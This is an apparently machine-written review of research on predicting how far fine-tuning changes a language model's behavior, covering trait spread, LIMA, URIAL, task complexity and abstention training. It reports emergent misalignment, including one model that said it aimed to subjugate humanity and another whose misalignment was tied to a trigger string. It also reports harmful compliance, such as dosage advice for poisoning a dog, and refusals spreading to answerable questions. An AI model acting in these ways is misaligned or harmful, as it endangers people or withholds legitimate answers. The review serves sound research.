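# Predicting How Far a Few Training Examples Will Change a Language Model's Behavior

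## What is being predicted, and from what information

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further, usually on prompts paired with the answers it should give. Developers use it to set a tone or format, teach a refusal policy, or adapt a model to a field such as law or medicine. Some training sets change the model's behavior only on prompts that resemble the training examples, while others that are no larger change it on almost all prompts. Developers mostly find out which kind they have by training the model and then testing it. Research on predicting the outcome before training is new, and much of it starts from one explanation of the broad changes, that fine-tuning strengthened something the model had already learned.

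Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested a case in which they knew what the model had learned because they had taught it themselves. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 synthetic documents about Acaciawl, a fictitious character that loves owls and acacia trees. This alone had almost no visible effect on the model's stated favorites. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 short answers that name the owl as its favorite animal. Although these answers concerned only animals, the model also began to name the acacia as its favorite tree. When they instead fine-tuned the document-trained model on 1,000 answers favoring cats, it learned to prefer cats and named the acacia in none of 100 test answers. A copy of the model that had never seen the documents did not name the acacia either after fine-tuning on the owl answers.

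The owl answers spread in one model but not in another, and even a close reading of them would not show which, so a forecast needs information from the model as well as the data. The acacia is a harmless example of spread, but the same training method also produced a model that was trained to profess an interest in quantum mechanics and then said its goal was to subjugate humanity.

### Inside the model

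In pretraining, an optimizer adjusts a language model's billions of weights until the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues from those weights with far less data. Each example is a demonstration that pairs a prompt x with a desired answer y, and training makes that answer more probable by lowering −log p(y | x). This objective contains no term for any other prompt, so any change in the model's behavior on other prompts is a by-product. Developers can't simply set the breadth of these changes, so they have to forecast it.

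LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a model that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small added set. For example, a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adds to it the product of two thin matrices that together hold about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A higher rank allows more complex changes to the matrix.

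As a language model reads or writes text, each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Some directions in the space of these vectors track something recognizable, such as whether the text is in French or whether an answer flatters the user. Researchers call these directions features. Features are hard to pick out because they overlap and a model seems to use more of them than its vectors have entries. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network used to find them, which learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a list of many thousands. Researchers hope each feature in the list stands for one concept, and some do, but others don't fit any label.

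Steering a model along a direction means adding a vector in that direction to its activations while it runs. Hahm and colleagues took the average activation over answers that favor owls, subtracted the average over answers that favor something else or refuse, and added the difference at one layer while their document-trained model answered questions about trees. At the best layer and strength, six answers in ten named the acacia. The effect persisted when they removed the component that the owl vector shared with the acacia vector. Two behaviors can therefore be linked even if their directions don't overlap, so a forecast based only on overlap could miss the link.

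In in-context learning, the user places a few example exchanges in the prompt, and the model imitates them in its later responses. This involves no training and no vectors.

### Three kinds of breadth

Breadth is how far a trained behavior appears in places that the demonstrations did not cover. Researchers measure rather different things under that heading.

One way a change can spread is across topics. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unsafe medical advice and then asked them about cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. Medical questions are in-domain here because the training set contains prompts of that kind, and the other topics are out-of-domain. The researchers tested for the same behavior in every topic. They call it a persona, meaning a consistent pattern of conduct that can be described briefly, such as "unsafe"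 or "sycophantic" (given to flattery and easy agreement).

Breadth across contexts is how far a trained behavior carries over when the topic stays the same but the setting changes. The setting varied is most often the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work the word "goblin" into its answers. After training with no system prompt, the word appeared in 46.4% of answers under a range of other prompts. After training on the same data under particular system prompts, it appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere.

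Breadth across traits concerns behavior that the demonstrations never showed, like the acacia. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest survey of it among these studies, in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained models on one value at a time and measured the shift on 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. Their test items are dilemmas in which two values recommend different actions. They score a rise as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, a model that sided with honesty in 40% of the relevant dilemmas before training and 70% after scores 0.5, because it rose 30 points out of a possible 60. They score a fall as a negative share of the starting rate, so a score of −1 means that the model never sides with the value after training.

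Emergent misalignment, the broad harmful conduct that can follow training on narrowly harmful data such as insecure code, crosses topics and traits at once, but it can spread widely across topics without spreading far across contexts. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each under a system message with an arbitrary code string, and added a penalty for changing the model's answers when no system message was present. On general questions unrelated to finance, the model gave misaligned answers 61.3% of the time with the code string in place and 4.6% of the time under other prompts. A forecast of how far the effects of training will spread therefore needs to specify whether it covers spread across topics, traits or contexts.

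### Small changes are not narrow changes

A small intervention does not necessarily have a narrow effect, partly because "small" can refer to several quantities. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant with 1,000 demonstrations. That is few examples, but ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA changes few weights, but a developer can run it on a million examples, while a short prompt changes no weights.

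Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all of these on one scale, the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the pretrained model. Such a program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples with the code to train on them, or LoRA weights. On grade-school math with the open model Olmo3-7B, prompts did best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and LoRA weights among the longest. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo3-32B's score on the same problems from below 30% to 72.2%.

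This scale measures how much information it takes to reach a score on the intended task. It does not measure what else changes, and the evidence suggests that using less information does not keep those other changes small. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the rank of LoRA in one model and measured how steeply unsafe answers outside the training domain rose with unsafe answers inside it. The slopes stayed close to those from fine-tuning all the weights, differing by at most 0.13. More strikingly, Hahm and colleagues found that a one-sentence system prompt that professed a fondness for owls, and did not mention trees, brought out the acacia preference in 56% of the document-trained model's answers, averaged over three wordings.

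### Three grades of prediction

Some forecasting methods have much more information than others, and comparing them without accounting for this makes the best-informed ones look better than they are. It helps to sort the methods into grades by how much information they have.

A grade 1 forecast uses only the untrained model and the training data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the untrained model over the candidate data, average the activation at the last token of each example, and add that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. Any shift in the answers is the forecast. Liu and colleagues do not use the training data. They build their vectors for each value from example answers that the untrained model generates, and their forecast is how closely the vectors for two values align.

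Grade 2 adds the results of training other models. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions that spans 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase the rate of a given failure mode, by more than harmless fine-tuning does. Their forecaster uses both the dataset and how often each failure mode appeared in earlier training runs. They fit it on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest. A developer with good records can do this easily, but there are no such records for a behavior that nobody has tracked before.

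In grade 3, the target model has already been trained, and the forecaster sees its in-domain behavior but no out-of-domain test results. Mukherjee and colleagues use other models to fit a line relating, for example, the rate of unsafe answers on medical questions to the rate on home repair questions. They then use that line to predict a new model's home repair rate from its medical rate. This saves out-of-domain testing but not training. It only works for pairs of domains already tested on other models, so it cannot predict problems in a domain nobody has tested.

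The same measurement can be used in more than one grade. Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues compute how far a system prompt moves the model's activations from their default. This distance helps to rank training prompts by how narrow the result will be, which is grade 1. Converting the distance into an expected percentage of goblins would be grade 2, because it would require a record of past runs.

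### Scoring a forecast

A useful forecast gets the direction of the change right, gets its size about right, and does better than a trivial rule. Results from Wang and colleagues show that a forecast can meet some of these criteria but not others. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on four datasets that look innocuous but shift the model's stated favorites, and compared their grade 1 forecast with the share of answers that name the favored target.

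| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The panda and UK forecasts are good. The Reagan forecast gets the direction right but predicts only a small fraction of the change, and the New York forecast gets the direction wrong. Wang and colleagues' method does better than a keyword search, a language model that judges the data by its meaning, and random vectors. Forecasting no change is a harder baseline to beat. Over these four targets, that forecast is off by 46 percentage points on average, and the method is off by about 40.

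Many studies instead report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. Suppose the forecasts for three training sets are 5, 10 and 20 points and the actual changes are 20, 40 and 80. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1, even though every forecast is only a quarter of the actual change. The Spearman correlation replaces the values with their ranks, so it measures only how well the forecasts match the order of the outcomes. Zhao and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.72 in one model between their distance and the narrowness of the result. They state that the distance ranks training contexts but is not a calibrated estimate of spread.

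Liu and colleagues reach a Spearman correlation of at most 0.45, while a baseline that compares written descriptions of the values reaches 0.05. Any method of their type could reach at most about 0.89, because similarity is symmetric and the effects of training are not. One of the pairs planted by Hahm and colleagues showed this asymmetry. Training a model to explain science in the voice of a rubber duck also led it to discourage human friendships, but training it to discourage friendships never led it to use the duck's voice.

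For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the behavior emerged has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Suppose the forecasts were 0.9 and 0.4 for two cases where the behavior emerged, and 0.6 and 0.1 for two where it did not. There are four ways to pair a case from the first group with one from the second, and the first group's case has the higher forecast in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving all of them would not change it.

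The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the behavior emerged and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 when the behavior emerges and 0.64 when it does not. In the test set that Chen and colleagues use, the behavior emerges in only about 22% of cases. Plain accuracy is nearly worthless here because always answering "no" is right about 78% of the time. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is too easy to beat, since always forecasting the base rate of 0.22 gives about 0.17.

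Chen and colleagues include seven simple baselines, among them the base rate of each failure mode and a majority vote of the other models trained on the same data. They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the four inputs of their fitted formula and asked it for a probability. It ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, with an AUROC of 0.785 against 0.801. Its Brier score was worse, at 0.206 against the formula's 0.134, and predicting 0.22 for every case would have scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

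## Instruction following from about a thousand examples

A model fresh from pretraining continues text instead of answering it. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, it may continue with a request for a cake recipe. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on a wide mix of requests paired with good answers. This is about as broad as a behavior change can be, since the tuned model answers requests on almost any topic. In 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities got most of this effect from 1,000 examples. Later work on broad changes has built on their explanation or disputed it.

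### LIMA and its hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues called their model LIMA, for "less is more for alignment", where alignment means turning a pretrained model into a useful assistant. They started from Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Of their 1,000 demonstrations, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts and answers in a uniform style, so they threw out Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, and they gave their own answers a steady, helpful tone.

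Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of commercial assistants as of April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Alpaca is a cleaner comparison because it used the same 65-billion-parameter base model as LIMA, and it did worse despite having 52,000 training examples.

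The model also gave good answers to kinds of request missing from the training set. Zhou and colleagues graded 50 answers by hand and found that half were excellent and 12% failed. They then collected 20 prompts with no counterpart in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine about a power company. On those, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed. Twenty prompts are too few to show whether the difference is real.

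LIMA tests the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On the web, a question may be followed by a careful answer, a joke or five more questions. A pretrained model can produce all of these, and on this view fine-tuning only teaches it to give the careful answer. If that is right, a small training set should be enough.

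To find out what such a set needs, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model, with seven billion parameters, on different collections and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, the varied questions of Stack Exchange led to a higher grade than wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the grade by half a point. Increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold did not raise it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sites also differ in other ways, so the result on variety is the least certain of the three.

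Some small additions to the training set changed the model's behavior substantially. The original 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and in ten live conversations LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training set, it failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. In another trial, they added six examples that required a particular structure, such as a product page with fixed headings. The model could then write a marketing plan in the five parts a user had listed, though no training example concerned marketing. The evidence for this second effect is weak because it comes from only a few test questions.

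Refusals generalized less well. The training set included 13 examples that declined a harmful request in whole or part. LIMA then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When one user asked for something undetectable to put in the food of a neighbor's barking dog, the model suggested an allergy drug and started on the dosage. The hypothesis doesn't explain why 30 dialogues had a much larger effect than 13 refusals. Perhaps pretraining text contains many conversations and structured documents but few polite refusals, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

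### Prompts, bare answers and poems

If fine-tuning only selects a format, a prompt that selects the same format should work as well. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions for an assistant and three example exchanges in a chatty, well-organized style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With this prompt, the pretrained Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. The pretrained Llama-2-7B did slightly worse with the prompt than its fine-tuned version, averaging 4.33 compared with 4.47.

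Even a shortened version of the prompt had a large effect on safety. Lin and colleagues cut it down to the instructions and a single example, about renewable energy, and gave it to Llama-2-70B. The model's safety grade was 4.88, compared with 1.50 for a bare template. The example had nothing to do with safety, but the instructions did ask the model to be harmless.

Lin and colleagues also compared aligned and pretrained models token by token. They had an aligned model write an answer, then at each token gave the text so far to the pretrained version and recorded where it ranked the aligned model's choice. The pretrained version ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in words that convey style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they clustered near the start of the answer.

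This supports the hypothesis, but less strongly than the percentages suggest. At every step the pretrained model was continuing an answer that the aligned model had started, which made agreement much easier. The few places where the models disagreed may also be the hard ones to get right. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a weak program might pick the same move as a strong one 95% of the time and still have no simple way to find the other 5%.

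*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that URIAL did worse than official fine-tuning on a standard test with a follow-up question in each conversation. Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 out of 10 with the URIAL prompt, while the official fine-tuned version scored 8.74. Most of the gap came from the follow-up questions, where the scores were 5.09 and 8.51. The paper also found that scores depended heavily on how tokens were chosen. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token and penalized repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first question with no examples at all, and 6.99 with the three URIAL examples. So the examples contributed less than they had seemed to, but this hardly counts against the hypothesis, because the model could follow instructions quite well without any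 examples.

In one variation, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues deleted the questions from the three examples and kept the answers. The score was 6.94, almost the same as with both questions and answers. With only the questions, it fell to 5.90. The model apparently needed examples of good answers but not the questions they belonged to.

Hewitt and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They replaced every prompt in the LIMA data with an empty string and trained on the answers alone, so nothing in the training connected an answer to a request. They call this response tuning. A language model then compared outputs against those of a copy trained on the full LIMA data, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time, and the pretrained model won 2.4%. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses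 the same method and also finds that models trained this way can process instructions.

Hewitt and colleagues explain this with what they call the response ranking capability. Take two requests x and x′ with good answers y and y′. A model has the capability for this pair if p(y | x) > p(y′ | x), meaning that, given x, it assigns a higher probability to the answer to x than to the answer to x′. Pretrained Llama-2-7B had it for 80.4% of pairs and the instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. The pretrained model already matches answers to requests, but it gives every good answer such a low probability that it rarely produces one. Response tuning raises the probability of good answers in general, and the model's existing ranking usually favors the one that fits the request.

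The training answers also don't have to be good answers to most requests. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on one narrow task at a time and compared them with the LIMA-trained copy as before.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without prompts | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Math word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
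| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Requests for Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems explained in plain prose how the US states got their names. Training on poems had taught it to respond to requests of all kinds, but it wrote verse only when a request resembled one for a poem. A model trained on math set out worked calculations only when a request resembled a math problem. But every answer in its training data ended with four hash signs and a whole number, and it ended most of its own answers that way, whatever the topic. The math training set thus produced a broad improvement, a narrow style and a broad but pointless habit, so there is no single answer to how far a dataset's effect will spread.

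By contrast, almost everything the chess-trained model wrote was a chess game, including its answer about the states. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because games begin with one of very few moves, which makes the opening tokens highly predictable. The chess and recipe sets had 1,000 examples each, so anyone forecasting from the number of examples would have expected the same breadth from both.

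Hewitt and colleagues tested how small the necessary change might be by adjusting the pretrained model's token probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules make the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, penalize tokens already used in it, and shift the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, and dropping any one rule cut its win rate to between 10% and 17%.

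These win rates are still well below half, so the narrow training sets and the rules produced mediocre assistants. The models may also have seen instruction data in pretraining, which would make the results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues can't rule that out for Llama-2, so they also tested OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included any such data, and the results were similar.

### What a thousand examples do not supply

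Most of this evidence comes from human or machine judges who read two answers and pick one. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) instead used tests with right and wrong answers. It fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples in math, coding, instruction following and "multihop" questions, which take two or more steps of recall. Scores kept rising as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b depends on the task and model. If b were 4, for instance, 16 times as many examples would double the score, whereas the ablation in LIMA found no gain from the same increase.

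The two results conflict less if the judges are unreliable. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The first solved 14.7% of new math problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the math-trained copy 0.24% of the time. Scores from such a judge could easily plateau while the underlying ability was still improving. On multihop questions, though, GPT-4o preferred the better-informed model by 57% to 20%, so its judgments do reflect content in some cases.

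Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors leveled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the largest training sets. A developer who checked only the format of the answers would have stopped collecting data far too early.

Their test of new knowledge is less convincing. They fine-tuned the model on 100 news events from after its pretraining. A copy that had first trained on multistep reasoning then answered 81% of direct questions and 55% of two-step questions about the events, while a copy without that training answered 65% and 37%. They conclude that the reasoning training helped the model learn new facts. But before fine-tuning on the events, the first copy already scored 32% and 27%, against 8% and 12% for the second. The gains were therefore roughly equal, at 49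 and 28 points for the first copy and 57 and 25 for the second. The experiment does show that fine-tuning can add facts, but a hundred news items don't refute Zhou and colleagues' claim that a model's knowledge is learned "almost entirely" during pretraining.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) instead built a model that has only the superficial part of alignment, by changing only the last step of the computation. A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, and its output layer, a matrix W, turns h into a score for every possible next token, Wh. They took a pretrained model, froze everything that produces h, and trained a correction to W until the token probabilities matched those of the aligned model as closely as possible. The correction changes how the model scores tokens, but the model still computes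 h from the text exactly as before. They define superficial knowledge as whatever this correction could reproduce.

With Llama-2, the correction removed all the toxic and unsafe answers that alignment removed. On the other tests, it recovered an average of 78% of the gain in truthfulness but only 58% of the gain in math. In one problem about pastry prices, the corrected model matched the aligned model's orderly layout and got each subtotal right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of the aligned model's correct total of $694.

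Chen, Perin and colleagues also tested copies trained on the LIMA data. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful questions rose from 66% to 84%. The habit of giving helpful answers had spread to requests that the model should have refused, despite the 13 refusals in the data.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), an experiment with a one-billion-parameter model, also shows a split between form and ability. Demonstrations that supplied only the form of an answer taught the form, and reasoning improved in the reinforcement learning that followed. Other demonstrations may teach more than form. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates making reachable behavior more likely from extending what the model can reach. Demonstrations of high enough quality may do the second,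 by passing on behavior that the model would not have produced by itself.

### Task complexity

By this stage the disagreement was partly about definitions. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples will bring a model to its best possible score. Zhou and colleagues had never said how high a model must score to count as having a capability, or how much training counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave both quantities open in their definitions.

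They start with a task T, which consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring an output. For grade-school math, the inputs are word problems and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a score d is then

C(T at d) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d.

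This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of word problems, it would need to handle English, planning and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. If the program can also use the weights θ of a language model, the length of the shortest one is C(T at d | θ). They used this length to compare prompts, training examples and LoRA weights.

The first quantity minus the second is the information the model holds about the task. A model is (b, d)-adaptable to a task if C(T at d | θ) is at most b, meaning that b bits or fewer are enough to get a score of d from it. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that a pretrained model is (b, d)-adaptable, for a small b and a high d, to many useful tasks with a high C(T at d). Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for "small" or "high", so they plot the whole curve of score against length.

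They did this for three tasks: grade-school math, translation from English to French, and instructions that a computer can check, such as "use only lowercase". The models were SmolLM3, with three billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo3. To keep the programs short, they used the model to compress any text in them. Text with probability p under the model takes about −log₂ p bits, so examples to which the model already assigns high probability add almost nothing to a program's length.

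The math curve for Olmo3-32B largely settles the argument. A program of half a kilobyte raised the score by more than 40 points, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph in a standard image collection, reached 78.4%, only about six points more. Zhou and colleagues were looking at the steep part of a curve like this, and Raghavendra and colleagues at the long, gradual rise after it. Longer programs barely improved on 78.4%, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that further gains may take much more information.

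Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits of information to reach its best math score but about 25 million to reach its best score on the checkable instructions, even though rules about commas and lowercase letters look like pure format. The tasks therefore don't divide neatly into format and ability.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured the same models at different points in their training. With random weights, the best program they found for Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of the math problems. After pretraining, the best program solved 67.6%, but it had to be long. After post-training (the developer's own instruction tuning and reinforcement learning), programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference, because the model was already near its best. Post-training had shortened the program needed to reach the good scores that pretraining made possible. Part of this reduction could be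 because the developers included training data for both the math test and the checkable instructions in post-training.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues disagree with Chen, Perin and colleagues about the output layer, and see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can read it off. When they adapted Olmo3-7B to math by training only the output layer, the resulting programs were long and scored poorly. A much shorter program of another kind might supply what this method misses, so its failure doesn't show that the missing part is deep.

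Their measure has weak points. No procedure can compute task complexity in general, so every figure is an upper bound, set by the shortest program found so far. They could not estimate C(T at d) without a model, so they assume, very plausibly, that these tasks are complex when no model is available. The program lengths also depend on what is counted. They exclude software libraries but include the Python script that runs a prompt or a small training set, and that script takes roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits. Most of the half-kilobyte math program is therefore ordinary code, and the part specific to math is much shorter than the full program.

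### Short programs and broad behavior

A program of only a few hundred bytes does not show that the model's behavior changed broadly, because the score covers only one task. Two programs of the same length could reach the same math score even if one left the model's other answers alone and the other ended all of them with four hash signs.

A short program for a broad task, such as answering any reasonable request, shows that the broad behavior is within easy reach of the model. The URIAL prompt and the three handwritten rules are evidence of this kind. But a training set may or may not move the model to that behavior. Training on chess games and training on poems started from the same pretrained weights, so instruction following was equally close in both cases.

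For forecasting, it would be more useful to compare the length of the shortest program that produces a behavior everywhere with the length of the shortest program that produces it only on prompts like the training examples. If the restricted program is longer, perhaps because the same internal features are used for many topics, then training might tend toward the broad version. This assumes that fine-tuning favors changes with short descriptions, which the definition does not guarantee. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure how many bits such a restriction adds.

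### What is available before training

Most of these measurements can be made only after training, which is too late to forecast its effects. The token comparison of Lin and colleagues and the output-layer correction of Chen, Perin and colleagues both require an aligned model to compare with. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found their program lengths by writing or training many candidates and testing them all. Only the candidates that are prompts leave the weights unchanged, and even their effect on inputs outside the task is unknown until someone tests it. The power laws of Raghavendra and colleagues could help a developer who has tried 100 and 1,000 examples guess what 10,000 will do, but only to scores on the trained task.

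Another line of work tries to measure directly whether fine-tuning is eliciting an ability or teaching it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count the bits of useful information that a model absorbs from its training data. During the first pass through the data, they record how many bits the model needs to encode each answer just before it trains on that answer, which is its loss, −log₂ p(y | x). They add these up. Then they subtract the number of bits the finished model would need for the same number of new answers of the same kind:

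EDL = (sum of first-pass losses) − n × (average test loss of the finished model).

Suppose a model needs an average of 40 bits to encode each answer during a first pass through 1,000 examples, and the finished model needs 30 bits to encode a new answer. The excess description length is 1,000 × (40 − 30), or 10,000 bits. If the answers are random labels, the excess is close to zero because there is nothing general to learn.

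An ability the model already has should take few bits to bring out. *Bits That Count* measures this in language models and finds that when training elicits an ability, a few bits in a single example can often bring out a large part of the best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

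The formula's second term requires the finished model, so it can't be calculated in time for a forecast. An ordinary test of the untrained model can't replace it because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a latent ability and a missing one can produce identical scores before training. The test answers also come from the same source as the training data, so even after training, the measure doesn't show how the model behaves on other topics.

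LIMA is another reason to be careful with measures built on loss. During training, its loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse while ChatGPT's grades for its writing improved. A measure that subtracts test loss would have registered this as the model absorbing less. Zhou and colleagues ended up choosing by hand which version to keep, using 50 test prompts.

The response ranking capability is an exception, since Hewitt and colleagues measured it in pretrained models using only requests and answers. In principle, a developer could have used it to predict that training on bare answers would work. It can't predict which training sets will change behavior broadly, because its value is the same whether the developer is about to train on poems or on chess. It also hasn't yet been shown to predict anything, since both pretrained models had the capability to a similar degree, at 80.4% and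 74.5% of pairs, and response tuning worked equally well on both. A more informative test would use a pretrained model that mostly fails the ranking test. Response tuning should fail on that model too if the measure is predictive.

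## Teaching a model to say it does not know

Language models often give plausible but false answers to factual questions beyond their knowledge, which researchers call hallucination. Ordinary instruction tuning can encourage this because its demonstrations nearly always give an answer, whether or not the model had learned the facts in it. Abstention training teaches the model to decline such questions, usually by saying "I don't know". The change should extend to every topic, but only to questions the model can't answer. Developers can check question by question what a model can answer before training. This makes it easier than in instruction following to test whether fine-tuning brings out something already learned.

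### How abstention training works

Developers usually start with a set of questions that have reference answers and have the model answer them all. They keep the reference answer as the training target where the model was right, and replace it with "I don't know" where the model was wrong. They then fine-tune the model on the result and test it on new questions of the same kind and on datasets from other sources. Because the targets depend on which questions the model got right, a stronger model would get a different training set from the same questions.

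Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) developed an early version of this method, *R-Tuning*, which later studies use as their standard baseline. They used three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. In their main version, the target always includes the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had not. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of ignorance, as in the recipe above. Their training sets were larger than LIMA's. The smallest had 2,448 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. Another had 5,575 short factual questions from ParaRel, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. A mixture of five datasets had about 31,500 examples.

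Zhang and colleagues then tried questions that have no correct answer. Some assumed something false, such as that mice can catch cats. Others asked about invented things, such as the lifespan of a nonexistent animal called the Leogoteo. The table gives the share of questions that each model refused to answer. The researchers told the comparison models in the prompt that they could refuse.

| Questions | Model size | R-Tuning | Fine-tuned on answers only | Not fine-tuned |
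|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 3 billion | 87.3% | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| False premises | 7 billion | 96.6% | 18.4% | 8.9% |
| False premises | 13 billion | 95.9% | 6.0% | 24.1% |
| Invented things | 3 billion | 95.7% | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| Invented things | 7 billion | 99.2% | 20.6% | 2.0% |
| Invented things | 13 billion | 98.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

A model that refused every question would score 100% here, so this result alone doesn't show nearly perfect transfer. The replacement variant refused even more of these questions, but it was also tested on questions with answers. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 15 of ParaRel's subject domains and tested it on those and 16 others. Their figures for the seven-billion-parameter model imply that it refused about 16% of the questions it had previously answered correctly in the trained domains and about 49% in the new ones, so the tendency to refuse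 had spread further than the ability to tell when to refuse.

### Signals of familiarity in the untrained model

Zhang and colleagues call abstention a "meta-skill" that is not tied to a particular task. A more specific explanation is that a pretrained model already computes signals that indicate whether it recognizes a name or can recall a fact, and abstention training connects those signals to the words "I don't know". Abstention training on trivia questions could then also change how the model answers questions about medicine or sport, because the same signals are present there.

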